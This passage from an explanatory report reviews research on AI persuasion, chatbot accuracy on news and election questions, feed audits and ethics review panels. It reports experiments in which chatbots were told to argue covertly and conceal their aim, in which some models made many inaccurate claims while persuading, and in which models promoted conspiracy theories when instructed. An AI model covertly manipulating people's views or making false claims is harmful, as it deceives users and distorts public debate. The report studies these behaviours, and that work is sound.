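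The timing of the surveys favoured the open conversation, because participants answered immediately after it, whereas some of the covert arguments were weeks old. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for a covert argument within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was about 0.1 standard deviations, three times the overall figure. This comparison is only suggestive, since the users' own behaviour determined who was in that group. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 21 points would have lasted.

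Users of the covert chatbot rated it slightly more biased than the control group did, and were slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues infer that a company could persuade more only by having the chatbot argue more often or more forcefully, which would make detection more likely. This is plausible if the company only changes the chatbot's instructions on one issue. But a company could also train a model specifically to persuade, which Velez and colleagues did not test.

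### Do more persuasive chatbots make more false claims?

If chatbots persuade by making many claims, it matters whether those claims are true. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 models argued with 76,977 people in the UK. An AI fact-checker rated 81% of 466,769 claims accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

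The most persuasive of eight instructions was to rely on facts and evidence, but it also made some models less accurate. With this instruction, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5 it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instruction, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0%.

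The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The total number of claims predicted persuasion, and counting the false ones separately did not improve the prediction. The models probably made false claims because they ran short of accurate material when an instruction led them to make more than 25 claims in a conversation.

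In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, gave the same instruction to a newer model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra, and checked its claims by the same method. Opinion moved by 12.6 points out of 100, and 95.7% of the claims were accurate. They tried only this instruction, so they could not measure whether it still reduces accuracy, but any reduction could be at most 4.3 percentage points, compared with 16 for GPT-4o. The accuracy figure is more informative than the 12.6 points, which are a simple before-and-after change on issues where opinion had already proved easy to shift.

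Persuasive chatbots can be accurate, though some recent ones are not. In the 2026 contests with debaters and canvassers, some models were more accurate than the humans and others were far less accurate. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that instructing models to stress facts made Anthropic's Claude models and xAI's Grok more persuasive but OpenAI's models less persuasive. An assessor therefore has to measure both persuasiveness and accuracy in each model.

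A model that is accurate by default may also mislead when someone wants it to. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that people were not inherently less susceptible to an AI that misled them than to one that informed them. Instructing the AI to give only accurate information greatly weakened its promotion of conspiracy theories, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Truth does seem to give a persuader some advantage. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that AI persuaders won 81% of the time when they argued for the right answer and 71% of the time when they argued for a wrong one.

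### Changing minds, misleading people and damaging discourse

A chatbot can change people's minds while leaving them better informed. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau et al., 2025) reports trials with 2,858 people in which talking to AI about political issues strengthened belief in true information and weakened belief in false information as much as searching the web did. A chatbot can also mislead people without changing their opinions, as when someone who already wants a higher pension age believes an invented statistic in its favour but gives the same answer on the agreement scale as before.

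A large persuasive effect in an experiment does not by itself show damage to public discourse. A voter who hears fourteen minutes of accurate arguments about pensions and changes her mind has done what public discourse is supposed to allow. Anyone who calls this damage has to say what standard it violates.

One possible standard is that persuaders should not hide their purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the effect of revealing a chatbot's purpose. Labeling the content as AI-generated made no difference, probably because 98% of people recognized the chatbot without the label. When participants also read the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal its aim, their opinions shifted half as much, by 6.3 points.

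Nearly all of the chatbot's claims were accurate, and knowing its purpose doesn't tell anyone which arguments are bad. Some participants may have rejected good arguments because they disliked being a target, so the result doesn't show that half of the original effect was illegitimate. By O'Neill's standard of well-placed trust, disclosure helps if it makes people discount unreliable arguments more than reliable ones, which the experiment did not test. A separate reason for disclosure is that people can reasonably object to secret attempts to influence them, even when everything they hear is true.

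Another standard for judging AI persuasion is whether people have an equal voice in public debate. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI companies could tilt public arguments by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to the models. They also note that cheap advocacy could help small charities and people who cannot afford a lawyer. By this standard, the same persuasive conversation may be harmful or beneficial depending on who else has access to the same kind of persuasion.

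A chatbot's effect on public argument also depends on what it replaces. Much existing political advocacy is selective or misleading, so a chatbot that makes some false claims could still improve public argument if it replaced something worse, though it would do harm if it replaced careful reporting. None of these experiments measured what people would otherwise have read or heard.

### What a test before release can show

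A developer can run a persuasion experiment on a model before releasing it, because the experiment needs only paid participants and a chat window. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr collected 1,500 conversations in six days. Experiments on social media feeds are harder to run before release, because part of a feed's effect depends on what other users post and which accounts people come to follow.

Such a test could follow the study by Chen and colleagues, which compared seven AI models from four companies on the same two political issues, with 19,145 participants. On one issue, whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower, in-state college tuition, the study also showed some people a campaign video. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and four of the AI models raised it by 20.3 points on average. Comparing the AI models with an ordinary campaign method makes their effect easier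 to interpret. A developer could use the same conversations to count false claims and find out which requests the model refuses.

The results would go out of date quickly. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI released about seven months apart. The newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Developers would therefore need to repeat the test after major updates.

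Velez and colleagues' work shows how much the results of such a test can differ from those in ordinary use. Before launching their assistant, they tested its two models in single conversations about basic income with 1,000 people. The less persuasive model moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations. In eight weeks of covert use, the effect was 0.034, about one sixteenth as large. The first figure was a sound measure of what the model could do in a direct argument, but a regulator who used it to forecast covert influence would have greatly overestimated the effect.

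Much of this difference comes from attention. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes receiving a message from accepting it, and an experiment with paid participants guarantees that they receive it. Outside experiments, political conversations with chatbots are uncommon. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. If one voter in fifty had a conversation that worked as well as the open one, and every chatbot argued for the same side, support would rise by about 0.4 percentage points across the electorate. That could decide a very close vote if the effect lasted until polling day.

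Repeated use could make a chatbot more persuasive as people come to trust it, or less persuasive as they learn its habits. In the weekly surveys during the eight weeks of covert argument, the effect did not clearly grow. This is somewhat reassuring, but the experiment was short and covered one issue, whereas people may consult the same assistant for years and on every issue they vote on.

The standard test also compares one persuasive chatbot with no persuasion. In an election, people hear from rival campaigns, journalists and friends, and several chatbots might argue for opposite sides. Their effects could cancel out, or add up if most people used models that leaned the same way. A developer could study part of this before release by having each participant talk to chatbots on both sides.

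Changes in how people argue with one another would be much harder to test in advance. If people argued about politics with a chatbot instead of with colleagues and relatives, they might become better informed but lose practice in dealing with opponents. Comparing ratings from before and after a conversation would not reveal that loss.

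## Audits and surveys of systems in use

Researchers audit a system in use by systematically recording what it shows or answers and comparing the record with a standard. They do this because a test before release can't show what a chatbot will answer after its next update, or what a feed will offer a particular user on the eve of an election. They still need experiments to learn how the output affects people, and surveys to learn how many people use the system and believe it.

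### How auditors collect their evidence

The cheapest way to audit a feed is to pose as a user. An auditor might open forty accounts on a video platform, program half to follow conservative politicians and half progressive ones, and log everything the platform recommends to each. The audit doesn't require the company's cooperation, though the company may forbid fake accounts and block those it detects. Because the auditor controls what the accounts do, differences in what the two groups are recommended probably come from the platform.

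A scripted account that accepts every recommendation for six hours shows where recommendations can lead, but scripts don't behave like people, and real users may never go there. Later studies found that users often reached extreme YouTube channels through outside links and their own subscriptions, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) point out in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Many commentators had earlier suspected that YouTube's recommendations led viewers to those channels step by step.

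Real users can instead donate their data by installing a browser extension that logs their feed or by downloading and sharing their history. This requires their consent and some protection for the friends whose posts appear in the data. The main source of bias is that people who let a stranger record their feed may differ from those who refuse. Browser extensions also miss what people see in phone apps.

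Donated feeds alone can't separate the algorithm's choices from the user's. Someone whose feed is full of furious posts may follow furious people. An auditor can check by comparing the ranked feed with the newest posts from the accounts that person follows, collected at the same moment. This comparison requires either a chronological setting in the app or access to the platform's data, and a company can withdraw both. Quaritsch reports in *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* that X has rejected researchers' requests for data on elections despite losing court cases and being fined €40 million. The comparison may also understate the algorithm's influence, because its earlier recommendations helped determine whom the user follows.

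Auditors usually test chatbots by asking them questions and having experts grade the answers. This requires only the access any customer has, but the choice of questions, wording, date and product version can bias the result. Testing through a developer interface, which connects the auditor's software directly to the model, is convenient but can miss safeguards in the consumer product. For example, Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that in 2024 Anthropic announced a trial in which election questions to its chatbot Claude would trigger a pop-up sending users to a voting information site. An auditor using the developer interface would not have seen the pop-up.

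Auditors can reduce some of these biases by varying the conditions. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) describes a test of six models on 20 questions for each of ten US states, in English and Spanish, for a total of 2,400 answers. Fortune (2025) reports that MIT researchers asked a dozen models 12,000 election questions almost daily during the 2024 presidential campaign to see how the answers changed as events unfolded. Experts could not grade the 16 million responses by hand, so an audit on that scale needs automated scoring.

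### What Twitter's algorithm showed and what users wanted

Milli and colleagues audited Twitter, now X, in February 2023. Its algorithm ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would reply, retweet, linger or engage in several other ways. Companies can defend such a ranking by saying that people engage with what they want to see, a claim the researchers tested by asking users directly.

The researchers recruited 806 US Twitter users. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets in each participant's ranked timeline while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order. They judged what emotions each author expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see others like it. For political tweets, they also judged the author's leaning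 and hostility, and said how the tweet made them feel about each political side.

The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's or the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
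| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but they wanted its political tweets less than those in the chronological timeline. Twitter had found in its own experiments that the algorithm's ranking made people spend more time on the platform. Engagement was therefore a poor guide to which political tweets people said they wanted.

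Milli and colleagues tested one possible remedy, ranking by users' stated wishes, by simulating a timeline of the ten tweets each participant had rated highest. This timeline was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the opponents stayed about the same. Such a feed would be more pleasant, but it would offer less contact with opponents' reasons, which is one of the things public discourse needs. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility greatly reduced hostility without increasing exposure to the reader's own side. However, the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, far fewer than a platform has.

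The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. They rated tweets one at a time, whereas people scrolling through a feed skip most of what they see. The feelings they reported about opponents were reactions to single tweets, so these results don't contradict the experiments that found no lasting change when people switched feeds.

Later evidence on hostility is mixed. In the feeds that Piccardi and colleagues studied in 2024, hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones, but the two teams defined hostility differently and X's algorithm had changed between their studies.

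Recent work on elections has focused on how widely platforms spread each candidate's posts. Quaritsch reviews the Romanian presidential election of 2024 and the German and Polish elections of 2025. In all three, researchers and civil society groups reported that candidates had vastly different reach. These differences are a reason to investigate, but a popular candidate would reach more people under any ranking, so an auditor would need to compare each candidate's reach with what a chronological feed would have given them.

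### How AI assistants answer questions about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest expert-graded audits, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, each put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audiences and included "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and "Where is Elon Musk from?"

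Journalists graded 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, context, and editorializing (adding a point of view that isn't in the cited source). For each criterion, they could report no issues, some issues or significant issues, or say that they didn't know.

| Assistant | Significant issue of any kind | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
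| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

The 45% includes answers with sourcing problems, so it isn't an error rate, though many people quote it as one. Only 20% of answers had significant problems with accuracy. An answer with a sourcing problem could be entirely true but cite a page that didn't support it. Gemini raised the average a great deal, and the figure for the other three assistants combined is about 34%. Sourcing still matters for fact-finding, because a reader can't check a claim against the wrong page. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented lines from a satirical radio segment as fact and linked to a video from a British newspaper.

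The error rate also depended on the question. Journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A different set of questions could easily have produced a much higher or lower overall rate.

The graders' employers want more control over how AI companies use their journalism, which gives them an interest in finding faults. Each question also included an instruction to use the broadcaster's material where possible, which ordinary users seldom give. The audit didn't grade human-written news by the same rules, so it can't show whether readers of AI answers are worse informed than they would otherwise be.

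The BBC's part of the audit repeated a test the BBC had published in February 2025, and the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%. Refusals fell from 3% in the BBC's first round to 0.5% across the international audit, which may be convenient for users but gives assistants more chances to be wrong. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the EBU was still campaigning with the 2025 figures in July 2026, although companies had replaced many of the models by then.

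Newer tests have had more mixed results. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks and graded the answers to 22 of the questions. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the core misinformation on the sensitive civic questions. Typically, the models erred by giving outdated figures or by presenting rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Repeating the questions also showed that the answers were inconsistent, which a single round of testing like the EBU's would miss.

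In August 2026 the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested how six chatbots and four search engines handle foreign propaganda. They wrote 30 questions based on false stories from Russia, China and Iran. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had shelled. Every chatbot caught the falsehood (Abu-Fadel 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to spread them uncritically, but that the AI summaries above search results did worse. The test is especially useful because it compares chatbots with the search engines people would otherwise use.

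A month later, Reporters Without Borders found that chatbots were serving content from Russian state outlets sanctioned by the EU, as Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports. The two results are compatible, because a chatbot can reject a false story about a monastery and still cite a sanctioned outlet when answering another question.

### Answers to voters

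Questions about how to vote are well suited to audits because they usually have a correct official answer. They are also hard for chatbots because the rules differ between places and change between elections.

Failure rates in election tests depend heavily on what the testers count as a failure. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions on news topics, including elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The newsletter anchorchange reports that when the think tank Demos asked AI services about three Scottish constituencies, some answers included invented scandals or false claims that people needed ID to vote.

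| Test | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Forum AI, election questions | Any failure of accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |
| Forum AI, election questions | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Demos, Scottish election | Misinformation in the response | 34% |

The 90% and 36% failure rates come from the same set of answers, so the change in scoring rule alone more than doubled the rate. Demos's figure is close to 36%, but it comes from different questions about another country's election, so the similarity means little.

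For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), Washington Post reporters asked six chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every US county and analysed more than 3,000 of them. One guide, from ChatGPT, listed a Missouri Senate race that didn't exist. In 48% of cases, the chatbots failed to say which congressional district the address was in. They often went wrong by citing websites with incorrect information that also appeared to be AI-made. A better model would avoid these errors only if it chose better sources.

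States United's *AI and Elections* examined nearly 1,000 responses from ChatGPT and Google's AI in late 2025 and early 2026. Accuracy had improved, but the platforms directed voters to their state's election website less than half the time. Sending voters to the official source would limit the damage from a wrong answer.

### Who trusts AI for news

Audits can't show how many people read the answers or believe them. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* (2026) used a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* found that 10% of respondents used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% called AI their main source.

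A survey for Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found that one in five Britons used AI to access news (Ponsford, 2026, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*). The Reuters Institute found a much smaller share, but it counted only weekly use of standalone chatbots, which leaves out people who read AI summaries in a search engine.

In the Reuters Institute's survey, 20% of people trusted news from chatbots. The figure was 44% among chatbot users and 17% among non-users. Using a chatbot may build trust, or people who already trust chatbots may be more likely to use them. Surveying each person only once isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

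Overall trust in news stood at 37%, the lowest since the institute began measuring it in 2015. It fell by five points in both the US and the UK, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. However, Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026) reports that trust in most individual news brands held up in most markets.

These findings can both be true if people now get more of their news from sources they trust less. Suppose people give established outlets a trust score of 50 and posts in their feed a score of 20. Someone who gets 80% of their news from outlets and the rest from their feed would give their news an average score of 44. If the outlets' share drops to 50%, the average falls to 35, even though the outlets and the posts are as trusted and as accurate as before.

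A fall in trust therefore doesn't show that news has become less trustworthy or that people have become worse at judging it. If the posts in feeds are unreliable, lower average trust is a sensible response. Suspicions about who influences the news could also reduce trust. GIJN reports that across 26 countries, 70% of respondents thought media owners had undue influence over the news, and 70% thought politicians did. Some of those suspicions are probably justified, but a general question about trust can't identify which.

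A news source could also lose trust because of errors an AI system makes when summarizing its work. In separate BBC research cited by the EBU and BBC, 42% of UK adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. In the same research, just over a third of adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarize information accurately, a level of confidence that is hard to justify given the audits.

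Researchers could test whether people's trust is well placed by giving them a mix of correct and incorrect answers from the assistants they use, and recording which ones each person accepts and which they check.

### How large is the damage?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made the best-known sceptical case in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). They argued that generative AI would increase the supply of false content, but that plenty already existed and most people saw little of it. In their view, people's demand for misinformation limits its spread. They added that more convincing fakes would make little difference because crude ones already worked, and that the evidence that personalized messages are highly persuasive was weak.

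Much of the later evidence supports them. Few people rely on chatbots for news, and those who use them this way are disproportionately people who already follow the news closely. In the Reuters Institute's survey, a third of those who used chatbots for news had asked one to assess how reliable a source was. The chatbots in the NPR and NewsGuard test mostly corrected propaganda. Trust in news has fallen, but chatbots are unlikely to have directly caused much of the fall, because so few people use them as their main source.

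The argument about demand is weaker for chatbots' own mistakes, because it fits people who seek out false stories that appeal to them. A voter who asks a chatbot whether she needs ID wants the right answer but may still get a wrong one. The amount of false content also matters more when chatbots search the web for their answers. Almost nobody would visit an obscure AI-written page about a county election, but the Washington Post's test suggests that a chatbot may repeat the page's contents to people who never looked for it. ISD's earlier research found that hostile actors can exploit the same weakness by targeting topics with little authoritative information.

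Schaul and Duncan cite a survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. As a rough illustration, if each had asked one question about how to vote and one answer in ten was wrong, about 4% of adults would have received a wrong answer. With Forum AI's rate of factual errors, the share would be about 14%. Many would have noticed the mistake or found the right rule elsewhere, and some errors would not have affected whether they could vote. The number who were unable to vote because of a wrong answer was therefore probably much smaller, but nobody has counted them.

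Even when AI gives correct answers, it could also weaken fact-finding by taking readers and revenue from the newsrooms that supply the facts. The EBU and BBC cite the Financial Times, which reported a fall of 25% to 30% in readers arriving from search. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 9% of people used chatbots for news, and 4% (somewhat under half of those users) said they always or often clicked through to the original source. People may overstate how often they click. Publishers have also lost search traffic for other reasons, so these figures don't show how much of the loss AI caused.

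The sceptics therefore have a stronger case against predictions that AI-made falsehoods would flood public debate than against concern about AI search. ISD reports that roughly 10% of Americans get news from chatbots, while 60% read AI summaries of search results. Those summaries performed worse than chatbots in the NPR and NewsGuard test, but most audits of news and election answers have focused on chatbots.

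## Interdisciplinary review panels

An interdisciplinary review panel reads the plan for a project before anyone builds it. Auditors can start only once a system is running, when its design is hard to change. Panel members ask what the project could do to people outside the laboratory and what the designers intend to do about it. They may draw on scenario methods or earlier experiments, but their judgement covers only that project.

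### Why research ethics boards leave society out

In the United States, an Institutional Review Board (IRB) must approve most university research on human beings before it begins. The boards' rules go back to the Belmont Report of 1979, a response to abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. The federal regulation that followed, the Common Rule, protects the individuals whom researchers study. Under a clause quoted in Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained" in the research. The regulation gives effects on public policy as an example.

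Suppose a team wants to test a feed that ranks posts by how many replies they attract. An ethics board would ask whether participants had consented, whether their data were secure and whether a stream of insults might distress them, but not how the ranking might affect political argument if a platform adopted it. If the team trained its model on public posts and recruited nobody, many boards would decline to review the project because they would not count it as research on human subjects.

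The limit exists because almost any action could harm somebody eventually, as the review's founders at Stanford concede, and a board that could stop a study because politicians might misuse the results would have great power over what scholars are allowed to find out. But the limit excludes value risks almost by definition. In Stanford University's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, the philosopher Debra Satz says that some harms fall on social institutions and do not show up directly as harms to individuals. Her colleague David Magnus, a medical ethicist, gives the example of a team developing wearable robots. The team had thought carefully about the safety of its research participants, but not about the privacy problems that could arise when people wore the robots outside the laboratory.

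### How Stanford's review works

Satz, Magnus, the computer scientist Michael Bernstein and the political scientist Margaret Levi set up the Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to fill this gap. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes its design and first year. The founders had no legal power over their colleagues' research, and most AI projects at Stanford could proceed without an IRB, so they tied the review to funding, which few projects could do without. The university's institute for AI research agreed to withhold its grants until applicants had completed the review.

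Applicants send in a statement of one to several pages with their grant proposal. They describe the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then set out principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and say how their own design applies them. The founders added this second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

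The institute first judges the proposals' scientific merit and forwards only those it would like to fund. Each goes to at least two panel members, one who knows the proposal's broad field and one from a field that complements it. For a medical project, these might be a doctor and a historian. The reviewers write comments and score their concern from 1 (none) to 5 (very concerned). The applicants see the anonymized comments but not the scores.

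The panel meets to discuss the proposals with the highest scores and decides which applicants must reply. One of the chairs handles the correspondence, partly so that colleagues don't fall out, and passes the replies to the reviewers. This can take several rounds. When the panel is satisfied, it recommends the project and the institute releases the money. The panel can also recommend against funding, but the institute makes the final decision.

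#### The tutoring proposal

One of the larger proposals came from six faculty members in computer science, education and psychology, who wanted to build AI tutors and test them online and in schools. In their statement, they promised tools that would let teachers do much more, with fully automated teaching only where no human was available. The panel asked about three things.

The panel first asked what would make the system more useful for assisting teachers than for replacing them, since a school short of money might buy it to save on salaries. The applicants cited research that ranked teaching among the jobs AI was least likely to displace, and committed to designing the system for classrooms with a teacher present.

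The panel then asked whose data the tutor would learn from. A system trained on data from pupils who already do well might serve only them. The applicants put a team member specializing in inclusive education in charge of this part and promised to test whether the tutor worked equally well for different groups.

The last question concerned the system's goal, which was to keep pupils learning over the long term. The tutor might, for example, have to choose between two styles of lesson. One raises confident pupils' chance of finishing the course from 70% to 90%, the other raises struggling pupils' chance from 20% to 30%, and each does nothing for the other group. If the two groups are the same size, a system rewarded for the number who finish will choose the first style, and the pupils most likely to drop out will get no help. A feed that optimizes for clicks and neglects civility has the same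 fault. The applicants replied that solving this problem was one of the aims of their research, and agreed to consult experts on educational equity throughout.

The panel accepted these answers and passed the proposal, though the answers are of uneven quality. Designing for a teacher in the room is a commitment that somebody could later check. A general forecast about teaching jobs is little help in predicting what a school will do with this product, and a plan to study a problem doesn't solve it. Still, without the review, the applicants would probably not have had to answer the third question in writing before they received the money.

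### The first-year evaluation

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. All six large projects and ten of the seed projects had to reply to the panel's comments. The panel eventually supported all 41 because it judged that each had suitable plans for reducing its risks.

For 26 of the 35 seed projects, panel members raised at least one issue that the applicants had not mentioned. This is good evidence that outsiders see risks that a project's own team misses or leaves out. However, the panel passed 18 of those 26 projects without requiring a reply, so their teams were free to ignore the new issues.

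Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the seed applicants, and 15 of the 26 respondents (58%) said the review had influenced the design of their project, though five of the 15 agreed only "somewhat". Stanford University gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. Nobody responded for 12 of the 35 projects. If each of those projects is counted as one more respondent who reported no influence, the share falls to about 39%.

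Of the 16 researchers interviewed, four could name something concrete that the review had led them to change. An engineering team that had planned to study well-being in buildings considered refocusing the whole project on protecting privacy, with buildings as the test case. Another researcher changed how their team worked with local experts. Six more expected the review to affect projects that had barely begun. One researcher said that the panel's comments might have changed the design if the team had not already collected its data, which supports the founders' decision to hold the review early.

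The panel had part of its effect before it read anything. One engineer said the team spent two hours thinking up bad uses of its own technology, because it would have been embarrassing if the panel had spotted an obvious one first. Reviewers can have this effect even if their comments are poor, as long as applicants expect them to be good.

All 26 respondents were willing to go through the review again, although about eight would do so only if they had to. Most (73%) thought it made public criticism of their project less likely. Those who complained mostly wanted more help. A medical researcher said the panel had not helped with the hard part, which was deciding whether a project's benefits outweighed its ethical problems. One engineer, however, considered the last round of replies busywork that would not change the research.

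None of this shows that the review prevented harm. Nobody measured the funded projects' later effects on people. There was no control group of similar projects that skipped the review, and the researchers answered questions only afterwards, so nobody knows how much thought they would have given to ethics without it. A few had applied to this programme because they liked the idea of the review. The founders also evaluated the review themselves, although they had people from outside the panel and the funding programme conduct the interviews.

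That last gap would be difficult to close, because serious harm from a single research project is rare and may take ten years to appear. Changes to a project's design are easier to study. A funder could send a random half of its proposals to a panel straight away and the other half six months later. At the six-month mark, experts who did not know which proposals the panel had reviewed could compare the two sets of plans.

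By November 2024 the review had covered over 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, from more than 250 researchers, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the institute that holds back the grants. Its letter to the US National Science Foundation, written jointly with the review's organizers, describes a team that planned an algorithm to predict which new chemicals would be toxic. While writing their statement, the researchers realized that the algorithm could also be used to design poisons. They promised to publicize its proper uses and monitor who used it. The panel wanted more, so the team consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate and went back to the panel for help. The panel's organizers then began to develop a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine.

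### Which risks the panel finds

Bernstein and colleagues counted the themes in the 35 seed applicants' statements and in the panel's comments. The second column includes only issues that the applicants had not raised.

| Type of issue | Projects whose applicants raised it | Projects where the panel added it |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal representation in data or among users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for an IRB, such as participants' consent | 14 | 6 |
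| Involving affected people in design and use | 13 | 8 |
| Misuse by hostile actors | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to the population at large, such as job losses | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |
| Privacy | 4 | 1 |

Many applicants wrote about the safety of their participants, which was the IRB's business, and some panel members did the same.

The figures Stanford HAI published in 2024 are similar. Bias came up in 80% of projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and the worsening of existing inequalities in 60%. Privacy followed at 45%, then malfunctions (34%), the exclusion of affected communities (26%) and user error (23%). Damage to public discourse or fact-finding is not on the list. One team proposed a language model that would help teachers adapt lessons to individual pupils. The letter describes a discussion about struggling pupils and about teachers with little experience of technology.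 It does not mention the risk that the model might teach children things that were false.

The categories may hide some of these risks. A worry about machine-written propaganda would count as misuse, and one about political argument could have been counted as harm to the population at large in the first-year figures. Many of the projects also came from medicine or engineering and had little to do with how people argue or learn the news.

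The form probably contributed too. From the start, its instructions included prompts to think about consent, bias and who was missing from the data. For the second year, the founders added a list of the issues that panels had raised most often. This was a sensible response to applicants' requests for more guidance, but it makes a risk near the top of one year's list likely to be near the top of the next. The 80% figure for bias therefore reflects the form's prompts as well as the risks of the projects. A funder concerned about value risks could add a question such as "Could this make it harder for people to find out what is true?" and see how the answers change.

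The National Science Foundation already asks applicants how their work could benefit society. The letter to the foundation proposes asking about harms as well, such as a loss of trust in science. By O'Neill's standard, a panel would also have to ask whether that trust was deserved.

### Impact statements at conferences

Computer science conferences, where much of the field's work is published, have tried a different kind of review. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required authors to include a section on the broader impact of their work. Technical reviewers could refer worrying papers to a group of ethics experts. *Atomist or Holist?* (Greene, Dhurandhar and Shmueli, 2022) reports that other conferences followed. One of them, the computer vision conference CVPR, "strongly encourages" authors to discuss the consequences of their work but does not require it. In 2021 NeurIPS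 replaced the compulsory section with a checklist that includes a question about whether authors have discussed possible harm to society.

A conference can review thousands of papers from universities and companies worldwide, whereas Stanford's panel reviewed a few dozen proposals from colleagues. But by the time a conference reviews a paper, the researchers have already chosen their data, trained their model and run their experiments. They can add a paragraph about bias, but they are unlikely to start again. Greene and colleagues also mention a lack of guidance, unclear procedures and the time that statements take from other work.

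The organizers control only what is published in their own proceedings. They can reject a paper, but it may already be online, and a company can still release the product the paper describes. Stanford's panel has a similar weakness, since a team that dislikes its conditions can look for money elsewhere. The panel's founders cite this option when accused of threatening academic freedom, but their argument works only while most other funders have no such review.

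### Philosophers, social scientists and advisers at AI companies

Companies build most of the systems that affect public discourse, so the people best placed to influence a design are often employees. *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models* (Mohammad, Detrow and Yu, July 2026) reported that a growing number of AI laboratories were recruiting philosophers. Google DeepMind, for example, brought in Henry Shevlin of Cambridge to work on consciousness and moral responsibility, according to InternetUA's *Етика за мільйони* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an article in The Economist. The summary adds that some experts doubt the companies' sincerity and suspect that philosophers help them look responsible to regulators without changing their approach. One way to test that suspicion is to find out what the philosophers can change or stop.

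#### Writing the model's values

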